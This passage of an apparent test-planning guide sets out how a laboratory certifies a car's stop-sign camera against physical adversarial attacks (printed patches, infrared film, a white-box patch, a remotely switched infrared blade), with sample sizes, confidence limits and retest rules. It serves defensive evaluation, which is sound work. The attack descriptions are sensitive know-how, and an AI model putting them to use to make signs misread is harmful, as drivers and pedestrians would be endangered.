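The plan uses 300 approaches per attack, which support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% for that attack only. We chose this figure based more on available track time than on safety. If a patch stays up for two weeks and 50 cars with this camera pass it each day, a 1% failure rate means that seven of those 700 cars would run the stop sign. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 approaches per attack, or 750 hours for the five in-scope attacks.

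The team has to count approaches rather than frames. Ten drives, with one approach each and 65 frames per approach, produce 650 frames. If the camera reads the sign in all of them, counting frames gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/650, or just under 0.5%, but ten approaches support a limit of only 26%.

Approaches can also depend on one another. Ma and colleagues moved each car away after every run and made sure its sign memory was clear, because a remembered sign could have determined the next run's result. Runs with the same print in the same light also tend to have similar results. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in a group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.05, 300 approaches in groups of 20 count as only about 154 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2%. In groups of five, they count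 as 250, and the limit is 1.2%. Prints are cheap, so the team makes 20 copies of the best pattern and drives past each one five times in each of three light conditions.

For the patch and the poster, those conditions are sun, cloud and night. Zimmer and colleagues got their lamp to work in light of up to 1,100 lux, but Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day. The team therefore tests the infrared film at dusk and at night, since a midday test would make the camera look safer than it is.

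If the attack succeeds once in 300 runs, the upper limit on its success rate is about 1.6%, so the camera fails. Another 175 runs without a success would bring the limit just under 1%, but allowing them would give a camera with a true rate of exactly 1% a second chance to pass, raising its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%. If the team wants the larger test, it has to choose it in advance. It may have good reason to, since a camera with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing the 300-run test. With 475 runs and one success allowed, that chance falls to about 8%.

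The 95% confidence level applies to each attack separately. With five attacks, the chance that at least one limit is too low could reach 23%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small medical trials, recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence per attack, the plan would need 459 approaches instead of 300.

None of this helps if the attack was badly made. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "no events" result to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients it covered. For the camera, a thorough search means the attack passed the usual checks and the printed colours match the colours the team computed.

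The team also drives 300 approaches to a clean sign to measure how often the camera fails without an attack and to collect the recordings for the white-box test. As a control, it drives another 100 approaches to a sign with a plain grey sticker. In total, the team drives 1,930 approaches, which takes nearly 100 hours on the track.

### When only the white-box attack succeeds

Suppose the tests give these results:

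| Attack | Successes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| False-sign poster | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Query attack | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Infrared film | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Windscreen film | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| White-box patch, recorded approaches | 183 of 300 | Not part of the verdict |
| White-box patch, printed and driven | 14 of 30 | Not part of the verdict |

Pooling the first five rows into "0 of 1,500" and reporting a limit of 0.2% would be a mistake, because that limit applies to an attacker who picks one of the five at random. A real attacker would pick whichever works best.

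The printed white-box patch worked on 14 of 30 drives, so the camera withstood the ordinary patch mostly because the attacker didn't have the model file. If the white-box patch had worked on recordings but never on the road, the protection would have come from printing and daylight. The laboratory can pass the camera at 19 points, but that verdict now depends on its estimate that extracting the file takes 25 points. A second person should score the extraction independently, and the laboratory may want to try it.

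The report may claim that:

- the camera withstood five named attacks within the stated budgets, with an upper limit of about 1% per approach for each, if the approaches were independent
- a patch computed with the model file hid the stop sign on 61% of recorded approaches and 14 of 30 real ones
- the pass depends on the model file staying secret

It may not claim that:

- the camera is "robust to adversarial attacks"
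- patches in general succeed less than 1% of the time
- fewer than 1% of cars will miss a stop sign on public roads
- the white-box result doesn't matter because nobody has the file

This camera would fail a worst-case test, but testing only realistic attacks might never have revealed the weakness. Reporting both results lets a carmaker decide whether to rely on the file staying secret for as long as the cars are on the road.

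### What the report must record

Wang and colleagues had to rebuild three published attacks because none came with public code. They consulted the original researchers, but their version of SIB still succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% in the original paper. A second laboratory can avoid such differences only if the first records:

- the camera's hardware, software and model version, its exposure settings, and whether it has an infrared filter
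- the car's speed, braking strength, tracker settings and rules for remembering signs
- the attack code with its version, settings and random seeds, and the substitute models
- the finished patterns as files, with the printer, paper and printed size
- the light at the sign in lux, the weather, the sign's position and the starting distance
- the outcome of every approach, including abandoned runs, clean signs and grey stickers
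- the five-part effort score for every attack, and the reason for every exclusion

The printed size of test signs is easy to forget. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of stickers along the edges of signs, used samples printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs. The attacks succeeded less often at longer distances, and the researchers suspect lower image quality was partly responsible. A reader who didn't know the printed size might conclude that such stickers would fail at the same distances on a full-size sign.

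The pattern files should go to the approval authority and any laboratory that repeats the test, but not into a public report, because anyone with a printer could then use the white-box patch.

### How published frameworks compare

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry, has published a similar sequence of steps, which Awadid and Robert describe in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*. The engineer states the largest acceptable change in the model's performance at a given strength of disturbance, picks a tool, disturbs the test data and compares the result with normal performance. One tool runs PGD and two other attacks, and others simulate blur, sensor noise and dead pixels.

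Both plans set the limit before the test, but Awadid and Robert suggest that after a narrow failure the engineer can weaken the disturbance until the model meets the limit. This is a good way to find out how strong a disturbance a model can tolerate, but a laboratory that did it with a patch would certify the camera against a smaller patch than it had agreed to test. Their framework as described also leaves out attacker effort and printed attacks, but it is cheaper and covers natural disturbances, which this plan doesn't. Awadid and Robert could not publish detailed results from its industrial trials for confidentiality reasons, so it is hard to judge how well it works.

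*Artificial Intelligence*, the overview page from the German agency BSI, states that auditors need reliable criteria, methods and tools, and that existing IT standards don't transfer directly to AI. BSI's trial audit supplied a procedure but did not define the attacker. This plan could fill the three blanks in the draft SESIP requirement with "printed patch, 900 cm², 1% of approaches". Each of the other attacks would need a separate entry.

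### When to test again

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | The white-box patch and all patterns on recordings, then the track tests |
| Newly published attack | Its effort score, then a full test if it falls within the level |
| Cheaper tools | The scores of excluded attacks, starting with the laser |
| New sensor or lens | Every physical attack |
| Leak of the model file | The printed white-box patch, now as part of the verdict |
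| Field incident | The suspected attack, rebuilt from the car's logs and the scene |

Frequent software updates make the first row hard to keep current. The team can run the recordings overnight for every update, but the "below 1%" claim applies only to the old version until someone repeats the drives. Thirty approaches per attack would take a day and support a provisional limit of about 10%.

Suppose the laboratory had finished its tests in May 2026. A month later, *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) described a spinning blade of infrared lights that an attacker can mount on a sign and switch on remotely when a particular car approaches. The attacker doesn't need the model file, and people can't see the light. With a 30 cm version in front of a stop sign, one classifier misread at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 m.

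The attack works only in dim light, because the camera's exposure has to last at least one full turn of the blade, or 33 milliseconds at 30 turns per second. The researchers tested classifiers and detectors rather than a complete car, so their figures don't show whether this camera's memory or infrared check would stop the attack.

How much the laboratory has to repeat depends on why the camera withstood the earlier infrared film. This camera has only a software check, which the team tested against patterns from a lamp. A spinning blade produces different patterns, so the laboratory needs a new adaptive attack and another 300 approaches in the dark. A short bench test might have been enough if the camera had used an infrared filter, which Kühr and colleagues propose as a defence.
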